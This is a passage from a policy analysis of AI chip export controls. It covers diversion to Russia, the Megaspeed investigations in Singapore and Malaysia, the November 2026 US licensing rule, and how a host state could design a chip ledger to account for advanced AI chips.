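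Much of this trade may have been legal where it took place, so it does not necessarily show that the training failed. The priority list includes ordinary bearings, and a country that has not joined the sanctions does not have to ban their sale to Russia, however competent its licensing office is. The Russian case therefore tests a government's willingness to enforce other countries' restrictions at least as much as its skill in enforcing its own. Malaysia faces a similar choice about whether to enforce American rules on AI chips.

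Commercial ties matter even in countries with mature controls. Risinger and colleagues name six countries near Russia that had relied heavily on selling it priority goods: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden. These countries were generally also the slowest to cut their ties and the most likely to redirect exports to Russia's customs union partners. That is grounds for suspicion but does not prove evasion. Four of the six had graduated from EXBS, and the other two, Finland and Sweden, were established EU members before the programme began.

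### Where the trade went next

A transit state can stop a shipment without keeping the goods from Russia, if the buyer can get them another way. For example, before the war Russia bought static converters, a type of power equipment, about equally from China and from the countries that later imposed controls. By 2023 China had replaced nearly all of the lost supply, so a Russian buyer whose converters were stopped in Kazakhstan could probably have ordered more from China.

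Russia found processors and other integrated circuits much harder to replace. In 2021 it imported about $20 million of the most sensitive chips and circuits a month from the Netherlands alone. Hong Kong became the main source after the invasion, but its monthly sales were far below the earlier Dutch level. Some of those sales were probably Western products that dealers had re-exported at a higher price. Controls in a transit state should be more effective when few companies make the product, as with advanced AI chips, because buyers cannot easily switch to another manufacturer.

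Even when goods get through, diverting them can be expensive. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid about four times as much for Chinese priority goods as China's other customers did. The gap may partly reflect Russian firms buying better models, and Russia was already paying more than others in 2021. Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above world prices for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused these premiums.

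Several explanations may be true at once. A threat to its banks can persuade a government to act. The government then needs people who can write a rule, recognise the goods and question the importer, and outreach could help with that. Comparing Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan cannot settle whether it does. Both had received outreach and had open borders with Russia, and the EU praised one and penalised the other, but they also differ in size, wealth and dependence on Western trade.

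### What no study has isolated

No published study appears to have separated the effect of outreach on diversion from the effects of sanctions threats, trade interests and changes of route. This is difficult partly because EXBS picks high-risk countries, so its partners should have more diversion than other countries even if the help works well.

Suppose diverted shipments in a partner country fall from 100 to 70 a year after a training programme, while in a country without one they fall from 20 to 18. The partner still has almost four times as many, which makes outreach look useless. The changes over time give a better comparison:

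partner's fall (30%) − other country's fall (10%) = 20 percentage points

That would be a fair estimate of the effect only if outreach were the only change specific to the partner. If the US Treasury had warned the partner's banks in the same year, the warning might account for all 20 points. And if the missing shipments had moved to a third country, the donor could have gained almost nothing.

A real evaluation would also need those counts of diverted shipments, which no one has. End-use checks are the nearest substitute, because officials check in person. The Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) lists 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of them favourable and 38 unfavourable. Officials could not complete the other 94 (14 per cent), for example because they could not find the business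 or the goods.

The checks do not show that about 6 per cent of such exports were diverted, because BIS specialists picked them from shipments they considered risky. One specialist looked at transactions up to 12 months old, another went back as far as five years, and none carried out a risk assessment. The Commerce Department OIG also found that they kept no records of why they had chosen particular shipments. Court and penalty records do not provide evidence any sooner. BIS opened 290 cases related to exports to Russia or Belarus in the period and had closed seven.

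Donors could learn more at modest cost if they planned the evaluation before the training. A customs service with ten ports could train officers at five randomly chosen ports first and at the other five a year later. During that year, inspectors would open the same number of randomly chosen consignments at every port. Since all ten ports would face the same sanctions threats and national law, differences in what got past the officers would be easier to credit to the training. The inspectors would also have to watch whether smugglers moved from the trained ports to the untrained ones, because that would make the training look more effective than it was.

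## What do Malaysia and Singapore know about the AI chips on their territory?

In November 2026, Singapore and Malaysia were both trying to trace servers that companies had sent from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's police knew that the servers had gone to Malaysia but not whether they had stayed there, and Malaysia's trade ministry was asking its customs service much the same question. Both governments had controlled trade in sensitive goods for at least 15 years.

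### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry issued a directive on advanced AI chips under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the act's catch-all control. Anyone who plans to export the chips, transship them or bring them into transit must give the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that the chips may be used for a forbidden purpose. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, according to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's guide to the directive. Individuals can also go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum company fine is less than half the value of the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026.

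The directive draws heavily on American rules. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that the directive's main entry for chips has the same scope as the US entry. Permit applicants must submit the manufacturer's export control classification and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. If the system works, the secretariat sees the American permission for each lawful shipment of US-controlled chips out of Malaysia.

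The directive has a legal weakness, because the forbidden purpose must involve weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim concludes that, on a plain reading, a sender with no reason to suspect such a use does not have to notify anyone. A dealer who shipped servers to a Chinese internet company for a shopping app could make that argument. The ministry said at the time that it wanted to stop people from getting round the controls on US chips, a much broader aim than the legal text supports. The airport seizures suggest that customs applies the permit rule broadly, but a defendant could still challenge that in court.

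Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips and does not oblige data centres to name their users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and limits their Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. Nvidia, an American company, therefore receives information about chip use in Malaysia that the Malaysian government has no general right to demand.

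### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company based in Singapore. Its former chief executive, Alice Huang, reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Megaspeed's wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres in Malaysia.

US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced AI chips to China, which the company denies. Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it took its obligations under US export control law extremely seriously and welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

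The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Commerce and Justice Departments do not usually comment on open investigations, but they did so in a joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026), partly to correct what they called inaccurate information.

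On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them US-controlled goods.

A Chinese company could have benefited from Megaspeed's chips without receiving any of them. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, at a data centre in Johor. Whether US law already forbade such remote use is disputed. BIS makes several assertions about earlier arrangements of this kind in its November rule, and Morrison Foerster call them contestable.

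Malaysia's response changed within days. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because his government had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from abroad. Two days later he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see which law would apply. On 13 November his ministry said it had not cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left, according to Teoh. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry described the visits as routine monitoring.

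By 19 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari said Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants. He wanted to know who had re-exported chips and to see the cargo manifests they had submitted. Manifests may not be conclusive, since the papers for the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport described them only as computer or electronic components. The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament the review would also cover chips routed through the country, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

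The lack of answers was already costing Malaysia money. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for the US government to clarify its rules.

### A proposed law and a request for names

On 12 November Johari said that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. Companies planning a data centre would have to disclose who would operate it, where it would be and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) they would bring in.

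This would give the government much more information than it has now, but the proposal as AsiaOne describes it would leave large gaps. The number of chips in an application is only a plan, and the company may later buy more, buy fewer or sell some. The disclosure duty is also aimed at new projects, but 55 of the 117 data centre projects Malaysia had approved by November 2026 were already operating, according to Tan. Unless the law also covers those 55, it will miss the chips they already hold.

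The Malaysian government can check at least some data centre tenants by name. After the Entity List decision, some reports counted three Malaysian companies among the seven listed. The trade ministry replied that there were two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion. Citing records at the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (Mida), it said that the third company, an Indonesian subsidiary called PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian entity and was neither an operator nor a tenant of any data centre in the country. Mida planned to advise every operator not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. However, knowing a tenant's name does not reveal how many chips the tenant has or who its customers are.

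On 1 December Johari told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies and data centre operators that import Nvidia chips, according to The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026). The News International reported that Malaysian regulators and customs officials lack complete records of Nvidia's data centre customers in the country, and that a list would let them track shipments in a public registry.

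Washington may not have such a list. In 2025 Commerce Department investigators had to ask Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, which they had been investigating since 2024. Until November 2026, the United States had no general licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, so BIS would have no licence file for most of the earlier shipments. It could ask Nvidia and the server makers for their sales records, but these may list a distributor instead of the data centre that received the machines.

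A list would still be useful to Malaysia. If it named 60 companies, for example, officials could ask each one how many chips it had bought, where they were and whether it had sold any. They could then compare the answers with customs declarations. But the list would start to go out of date as soon as one company sold servers to another, and it would leave out anyone who had bought chips through a front company. For future shipments at least, Malaysia could get the same names without American help by requiring importers to report.

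### What Singapore could find out

Singapore has an older and stronger export control system than Malaysia, but its government says that it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) adds that the government expects companies in Singapore to take those controls into account. It will act against companies that use fraud to get round the controls if doing so breaks Singapore law.

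Singapore's chip cases are therefore about false statements. In February 2025 the police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. By July 2026 prosecutors had charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The authorities had seized or frozen more than S$56 million in assets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Megaspeed was still under investigation in November.

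This approach gives Singapore a strong case against a buyer who lied, without requiring it to enforce American rules. But the police still have to prove that the statement was false. The companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without the servers ever entering the Singapore market. To find out whether the servers had then gone somewhere other than the declared destination, the police needed records from the countries where they started and ended up.

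Singaporean authorities asked the United States and other, unnamed countries for help. They particularly wanted information about Supermicro, an American server supplier that had provided limited cooperation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. Singapore raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and asked the Justice Department and the FBI again several times from September. By November 2026 it had received "limited information or assistance in respect of the company". The ministry's complaint was about Supermicro, though news reports often applied it to the whole Megaspeed investigation.

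The US agencies stressed cooperation, saying that American agents and Singaporean officials had checked Megaspeed together in June 2025, according to The Business Times. Singapore dates the visit to 24 June and calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification, a type of end-use check. It also says that this was when it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed. The United States had been investigating the company since 2024 and Singapore since February 2025, so the two governments had run separate inquiries for about four months.

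A visit to the company in Singapore could not by itself account for servers that had gone on to Malaysia. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. None of the six other people under investigation had been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

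Malaysia and Singapore appear to differ on whether Singapore asked Malaysia for information. Singapore said on 12 November that it had sought information from "destination jurisdictions". The next day, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request about the matter from Singapore or the United States. Both statements may be accurate, since Singapore's police could have asked Malaysia's informally, or Singapore may have meant other countries.

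Singapore has since worked more closely with the United States. The two governments discussed the Megaspeed case at a senior-level meeting in Washington during a Singaporean minister's visit on 12 and 13 November (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said they were working on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls (The Star, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). If the mechanism gives Singapore quicker access to suppliers' records, it would address the police's main complaint.

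### What companies must now tell Washington

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changes what the US government will know about chips in both countries. Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries. A Malaysian data centre that sells a server to a local firm may therefore have to apply to BIS, even though the sale creates no customs record.

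The rule makes an exception for companies if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can receive chips for its data centre in Johor without a licence if the exporter, re-exporter or seller reports the transaction. If companies comply, BIS should therefore learn about new chips through either a licence application or a report. The rule's summary contains no commitment to share this information with the destination country.

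The rule's control on remote access applies worldwide. A company needs a licence to supply chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data centre starts providing that much after receiving the chips, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, and will decide licence applications case by case.

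Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Malaysia asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

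BIS also says in the rule that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia could find it hard to show that it had not tolerated evasion, because it would need records showing that it had looked for evasion. Anwar has ruled out conditions that would keep Chinese investors out of Malaysia.

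### How many chips reach the threshold

The rule sets the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so:

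TPP of one H200 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 chips in 42 servers would pass the threshold.

These are small numbers for a data centre. The 95 H200 servers would draw about one megawatt, while Malaysia's data centres have a total capacity of 1,400 megawatts. One medium-sized tenant could cross the threshold, and an official walking through a large building might not notice the difference between 90 servers and 100.

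The threshold also applies to the combined total across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a cloud company rents 400 H200 chips to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined 12.7 million TPP requires a licence.

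The law firm's description of linked sites does not mention national borders. If one site were in Johor and the other in Singapore, each government could count every chip on its own territory and still not know that the company had crossed the threshold. The two governments would have to compare both their chip counts and their records of which customers used the chips.

### Who can answer which question

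Each government receives different information, and much of it stays with the company or agency that first collected it. In Malaysia, customs receives import declarations, the Strategic Trade Secretariat receives notices and permit applications for chips leaving the country, and Mida has records of data centre projects. Singapore Customs handles permits for controlled goods that leave or pass through the country, and the police collect evidence from companies under investigation. BIS receives the new licence applications and reports. Nvidia has its sales records and some information about its cloud partners' customers.

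The table shows what each government can learn from these sources.

| Question | Malaysia | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imported the chips? | Customs has import declarations, but they may not distinguish AI servers from other computers. | Permits cover controlled goods in transit. Import declarations have the same weakness as Malaysia's. | Licence applications and reports cover new shipments. For older ones, BIS has to ask the sellers. |
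| How many are present, and where? | Mida knows the approved sites and some tenants, but has no known count of chips. | Officers can search premises, but there is no known register of chips. | BIS can estimate from sales and visit a site if the local government agrees. |
| Have they moved? | Permit files cover lawful exports and transit, but not sales inside the country. | Permit files cover lawful exports and transit, but not what happens after the next stop. | Companies that comply must apply or report before later transfers and re-exports. |
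| Who uses them? | Data centres do not have to say. | Police can ask during an investigation. | Licence applications should identify large users from restricted countries, but smaller ones may not appear. |

Most of the American answers depend on companies obeying the rule. A smuggler who would not apply for a Malaysian permit is unlikely to apply for an American licence either. American officials may also learn that a company bought 1,000 chips but be unable to check whether the chips are still there, because they need Malaysia's consent to visit. Malaysia could give its own officials the right to inspect data centres, but they would need to know how many chips to expect.

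Chips that arrived in Malaysia before 19 November 2026 are the hardest to trace. Neither Malaysia nor the United States generally required a licence for them, and no government appears to have counted them. BIS can add up the new shipments from its applications and reports, but without a count of the earlier chips, nobody can work out how many Malaysia has.

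## What would a host state have to record to account for its AI chips?

Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of Nvidia importers, but the list would not show how many chips are in the country. To count its chips, a host state needs a record of each one and a law requiring owners to report what happens to it. Researchers have proposed registries like this since 2023, mostly for the United States or an international body to run. Kazakhstan's system for tracking ordinary goods shows some of the practical difficulties.

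### Which chips, and in what unit

A host state could borrow a definition exporters already use. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule mainly covers two entries on the US control list, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers and other products that contain them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft bill on verifying where AI chips are, also lists chips and computers separately. A ledger law should also list both, or an importer of servers might argue it had imported no chips.

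These entries define chips by performance, which an official cannot read off a label, so the government would also have to publish a list of model names. It would be wise to start with a long list. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a forum post that proposes an organisation to register AI chips, points out that removing chips from a register later is much easier than tracing those left out.

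The government must also decide what counts as one item. Suppose a company owns 100 servers with eight chips each. If it removes two chips from every server and sells them, a ledger that counts servers would still show 100, even though only 600 of the 800 chips remain.

The best unit to record is probably the board or module, the smallest part that a technician normally replaces. Counting individual chips is impractical because they are fixed to boards and covered by cooling equipment. Each entry would include the number of chips on the board or module and the server it is in, so officials could still add up the chips.

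Most AI chip makers already give their devices serial numbers, according to the same forum post. The ledger should use a number that is hard to move to another machine, which rules out a sticker on the server's case.

### What an entry would contain

The most detailed published draft of such a record is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist want BIS to require a report when controlled AI hardware changes owner or location abroad. The report would give each item's serial number, product name and control list code, and state whether the owner has declared it lost. It would also name the new owner and whoever owns or runs the new location, and give the dates of the transfer.

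A host state could require much the same fields in its own law. Other offices and companies already have some of the data, as the table shows.

| Ledger field | Who may already have it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and number of chips | Customs has a description and quantity. | A standard model name and the number of chips in each server |
| Serial number | The manufacturer and usually the seller | A copy that the government can search |
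| Importer and arrival date | Customs, from the import declaration | Goods that enter a free zone without an import declaration |
| Current owner | The tax office may have sales invoices. | A link between the invoice and a particular machine |
| Site | The investment agency may know which data centres exist. | Which chips are in which building |
| Operator, if not the owner | The data centre, from its lease | A duty to tell the government |
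| Status, such as stored, under repair, lost or scrapped | The owner, in its own equipment records | A duty to tell the government |
| Re-export | Customs and the licensing office | Serial numbers on the permit |

A customs service or licensing office would be least familiar with recording what happens to chips between import and re-export. Malaysia's proposed disclosure rules would provide some of this information for new data centres, but only the number of chips a company plans to import.

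Some governments already certify arrivals. US customs officials, for example, can validate delivery certificates like the ones in Serbia's rules, according to BIS. Hong Kong issues import licences for strategic goods. BIS requires exporters of many controlled items to obtain a copy of that licence, or an official statement that none is needed, before shipping under a US licence. A host state that kept such documents in a searchable form would have the beginnings of an import record.

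### What owners would report

When an eight-chip server arrives, the importer would report its arrival and the serial numbers of its boards. The data centre would then report the installation, which ties the boards to a building. If the owner sells the server, the seller and the buyer should both report the sale, so that officials notice when only one of them does. The owner would also report moving the server to another building, sending a board off site for repair, re-exporting the server or scrapping it.

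The law has to define these events precisely. Grunewald and Fist count any movement from one address to another as a change of location, even between two buildings of the same company. They count sales, gifts and transfers between affiliated companies as changes of ownership, but not loans or leases. That exception would leave a serious gap in a host state's ledger if the chips stayed where they were, because a lessee could control them for years while the ledger listed only the owner.

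Their deadline is the last day of the month after the transfer. A company that sold a server on 1 March could therefore wait until 30 April to report the sale, and by then the server could be in another country. Serbia's 15-day deadline for reporting trade in controlled goods would suit a ledger better.

Grunewald and Fist would require reports only when an owner transfers more than 100 items within three months. This keeps the work manageable for BIS, but an item could be a single-chip board or an eight-chip server, so 100 items could contain 100 chips or 800. A company could therefore transfer 800 Nvidia H200s without reporting anything, even though the November rule's threshold for remote access is about 758 of those chips. A host state would do better to set a low limit, counted in chips, because small unreported sales would add up to a large gap in the national total.

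### The balance

At the end of the year, officials work out how many chips should be in the country, as they would for a warehouse, and compare the result with what operators say they have. Suppose a host state starts the year with 20,000 chips. Companies import 12,000, re-export 1,500 and retire 300:

expected stock = 20,000 + 12,000 − 1,500 − 300 = 30,200

Operators report 29,600 chips, so 600 are unaccounted for. The officials then obtain the exporters' records, which show 12,900 chips shipped to the country, 900 more than importers declared. If all of them arrived, the expected stock is 31,100 and the gap grows to 1,500.

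Officials have to investigate the two parts of the gap differently. Importers declared the 600, so officials can start with those importers and trace the chips from owner to owner. The other 900 do not appear in the host state's records, so officials have to start with the exporters' papers and find out who was supposed to receive the chips.

The total can also be correct when registered chips are missing. If a company sends 600 registered chips to China and replaces them with 600 smuggled ones, the total doesn't change. Checking serial numbers would expose the switch, because the 600 replacements would have numbers that aren't in the register. Officials should match individual machines wherever they can, and use the national total as a quick check.

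*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they can be counted exactly and each missing one has a particular explanation. A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid can only measure it approximately, so a small discrepancy may be only measurement error.

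### Innocent causes to rule out first

Many of the explanations for a gap will be mundane. An exporter might record a shipment when it leaves the factory in December, and the importer might declare it in January. Operators may have counted only running chips and forgotten those in a storeroom. The table shows how officials might reduce the gap of 1,500 in the example.

| Explanation | Chips | Evidence |
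|---|---|---|
| Still on the way at the end of the year | 560 | Air waybill and January import declaration |
| In a free zone, not yet declared as imports | 200 | The warehouse's stock list |
| Order cancelled after the exporter recorded it | 60 | The supplier's refund record |
| In storerooms, waiting for installation | 320 | Serial numbers, checked on site |
| Abroad for repair | 120 | Repair order and export declaration |
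| Scrapped, but not reported | 60 | The recycler's certificate |
| Still unexplained | 180 | None |

Only the last 180 would justify a criminal investigation at this point. Some of the others, such as the 60 scrapped chips, may still involve a breach of the reporting rules. An official should not accept any explanation without supporting documents, because a dishonest owner would give the same explanations.

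All operators should count their chips on the same day. Otherwise, if a server moves from one operator's site to another's between their counts, both operators may include it, or neither may.

### The opening inventory

The example assumed a starting count of 20,000 chips, but no government appears to have such a figure. An error in the starting count would carry over into every later year. If companies held 21,000 chips at the start and hid 1,000, they could send those 1,000 abroad and the ledger would still balance.

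*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments could establish a starting point through self-reports and physical inspections. Companies that bought their chips honestly have little reason to hide them, particularly if the law punishes a false declaration more heavily than a late one. A company with something to hide may not declare its chips, but the government could discourage this by forbidding anyone to buy, host or repair a chip that is not in the ledger, which would make undeclared chips hard to use openly.

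Sellers' records are a useful check on the declaration but cannot replace it, because some of the chips have already left. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. These figures are very uncertain because they come from a model based on a few reported cases. Even at the low end, total past sales to the countries on the smuggling routes would overstate the number of chips there now.

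### Servers, repairs and free zones

Chips usually arrive inside other products. Neither a declaration of "20 servers" nor the HS code shows how many chips the servers contain, so the ledger would have to include a list of the boards in each one. If a factory imports 800 boards and exports 100 finished servers, officials also need the serial numbers of both to check that none of the boards stayed behind.

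When a board fails under warranty, the manufacturer may send a new one and take the old one back. The operator then has as many chips as before, but an unregistered serial number has replaced a registered one. The repair report should therefore link the old number to the new one. Officials should also ask the manufacturer whether it received the failed board, because an operator could declare a working board faulty and sell it.

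The ledger should also keep an entry for each lost chip, marked as lost, in case somebody finds the chip in another country. US rules that BIS adopted in January 2025, as part of a wider regulation it has since largely rescinded, treated losses differently. They capped the computing power that some approved companies could install in a country, and chips that a company had lost, broken or resold did not count towards the cap. That made sense for a limit on installed computing power, but not for a ledger.

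In a free zone, the difficulty is mainly legal. If the law defines arrival as import for customs purposes, a server can sit in a zone warehouse for months without being registered. The government can avoid this by defining arrival as physical entry into the country and requiring the warehouse to report it. It might exempt servers that leave within a few days, since a busy hub would otherwise have to register many that are only passing through.

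### Where proposed registries would begin

A record that starts at the border depends on someone declaring the chips there. Most researchers would start the record earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identity and track it from the factory to a data centre and then to destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central database of serial numbers, past owners and declared uses, with routine audits of large data centres by outside firms.

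If a registry recorded chips from the factory onward, a host state with access to it would know which serial numbers to expect, and would notice if 900 of them failed to appear. Without access, it would have to ask each supplier for the numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers such a registry feasible in the near term, and notes that fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced generations of chips in 2023.

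How complete a registry must be depends on its purpose. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a developer could evade limits on AI training by spreading the work over many small sites. Doing so wastes computing power and therefore takes more chips, which are hard to hide from a registry that covers most of the world's supply. Missing a few hundred chips would have little effect on enforcing those limits. A registry for export controls must be more complete, because each chip that reaches a forbidden buyer is a violation.

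A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let owners keep their chips but require them to house the chips in monitored buildings. Countries could convert existing data centres with more than the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for this purpose, and would have to consolidate clusters of under 1,000. Having fewer sites would make counting easier, but a host state has less reason than the treaty's parties to force small companies to move their chips.

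The United States has already put a limited version of these ideas into law. In October 2024, BIS created a scheme under which approved data centres abroad could receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to report twice a year on their stock of chips, when the chips had arrived and who had received them, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). BIS largely avoided the problem of resale by forbidding transfers within the country, except to another approved site of the same company. However, the reports went to the US government, and the scheme covered only companies that had applied to join.

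### Kazakhstan's tracking system

Kazakhstan set out to track goods because its trade with Russia had changed in ways that were hard to explain as legitimate trade. Its exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from $12,000 in the year before the war to $3.7 million in 2022, according to Baker McKenzie. Washing machine exports went from none in 2021 to almost 100,000. Because the two countries are in the same customs union, customs declarations could not show which goods were leaving for Russia.

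*Kazakhstan to Strengthen Screening of Re-Exports to Russia* (Lillis, 2023) reported that in March 2023 a senior official announced an online system to track all goods entering and leaving Kazakhstan from 1 April. Baker McKenzie found no specific legislation behind the system and no published procedure for monitoring the goods.

The tax rules that took effect on the same day were more definite and are probably the legal core of the system. Kazakhstan's State Revenue Committee required companies to file an electronic accompanying invoice for all goods they traded with other members of the customs union. This gave the government a record of shipments that customs officers would not see.

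The rules for sales within Kazakhstan were much narrower. Companies had to file the invoice only for petroleum products, alcohol, and refrigerators and freezers. For these they also had to use a "Virtual Warehouse", an electronic account of the goods they held. The government had just cut the number of taxpayers subject to this requirement from about 80,000 to 5,000. The Virtual Warehouse is the closest thing in the system to a chip ledger, but in April 2023 companies did not have to use it for semiconductors.

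Small traders were still carrying sanctioned goods across the border to Russia in May 2023, according to Weisskopf's *Kazakhstan* (2023). A new system could hardly have stopped them within weeks, and later trade figures cannot isolate its effect because Kazakhstan also introduced other measures. It banned exports of 106 categories of goods to Russia and in 2024 launched a new customs platform, according to the International Trade Administration's *Kazakhstan Country Commercial Guide*.

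The country has since prepared to use navigation seals, electronic devices that report a shipment's position as it crosses the customs union. According to the State Revenue Committee's *Navigation Seals in the EAEU* (2026), it named an operator in September 2024 and has run pilot projects on roads and railways. Seals would help track chips in transit because they can show that a lorry has left its route. They cannot show where the cargo goes after it is unloaded, so they would not help with chips in a data centre.

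The tax invoice is the more useful model for a host state. When one Malaysian company sells a server to another, customs has no role, but the seller should issue an invoice. If the law required electronic invoices to include the serial numbers of listed chips, the ledger could record honest sales without a separate form.

### What a perfect ledger would miss

Even if every serial number matched, a Chinese company could be using the chips over the internet. BIS (2026) aimed its November rule at this kind of remote use. If Speedmatrix did run chips for Alibaba in Johor, as the New York Times reported, a ledger would have recorded them at the data centre there and shown none missing.

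To detect remote use, officials would need to know how long each customer used the chips. A data centre with 1,000 chips can supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year:

1,000 × 24 × 365 = 8,760,000

A customer that rents 800 of the chips for eight hours every night uses about 2.3 million of those hours, but a stock count would not reveal this because every chip would still be in its rack. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have been doing and then shows that too few hours are left over for a forbidden activity. The method is meant to rule out large AI training runs, and they expect even that to be difficult to verify. It would also require far more intrusive records than a stock count, because the operator would have to reveal its customers' business.

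A list of customers would be a simpler addition. The American scheme of October 2024 called for one, along with a description of how the data centre was using its computing power. The version that BIS adopted three months later dropped the description and required customer lists only from companies with approval for a single country, not from those with worldwide approval. A customer list may not show who is using the chips, because the company that signs the contract may be renting them for someone else.

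The owner's name can mislead in the same way. Grunewald and Fist describe a smuggling route in which a front company sets up a real cloud business, buys chips in bulk and sends only some of them to China. Such a company could register every chip on arrival and report honestly for months. A state relying on the ledger would discover the loss only when the company had to produce the missing chips, which could by then have been in China for most of a year.

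## How could outsiders tell whether the records are true?

A ledger contains only what people enter in it, so it can be wrong or incomplete. If Malaysia told the US government, or a bank deciding whether to finance a data centre, that the country had 30,000 AI chips, either would want evidence besides Malaysia's word.

The evidence needed to check a record depends on who might have got it wrong. An importer may have lied. In March 2026, US authorities arrested three people who had allegedly signed false statements that an order of 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not going to China (Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*). An official may have made a mistake, such as mistyping a serial number or registering a shipment twice. Or the state itself may be hiding chips, perhaps to protect a large investor.

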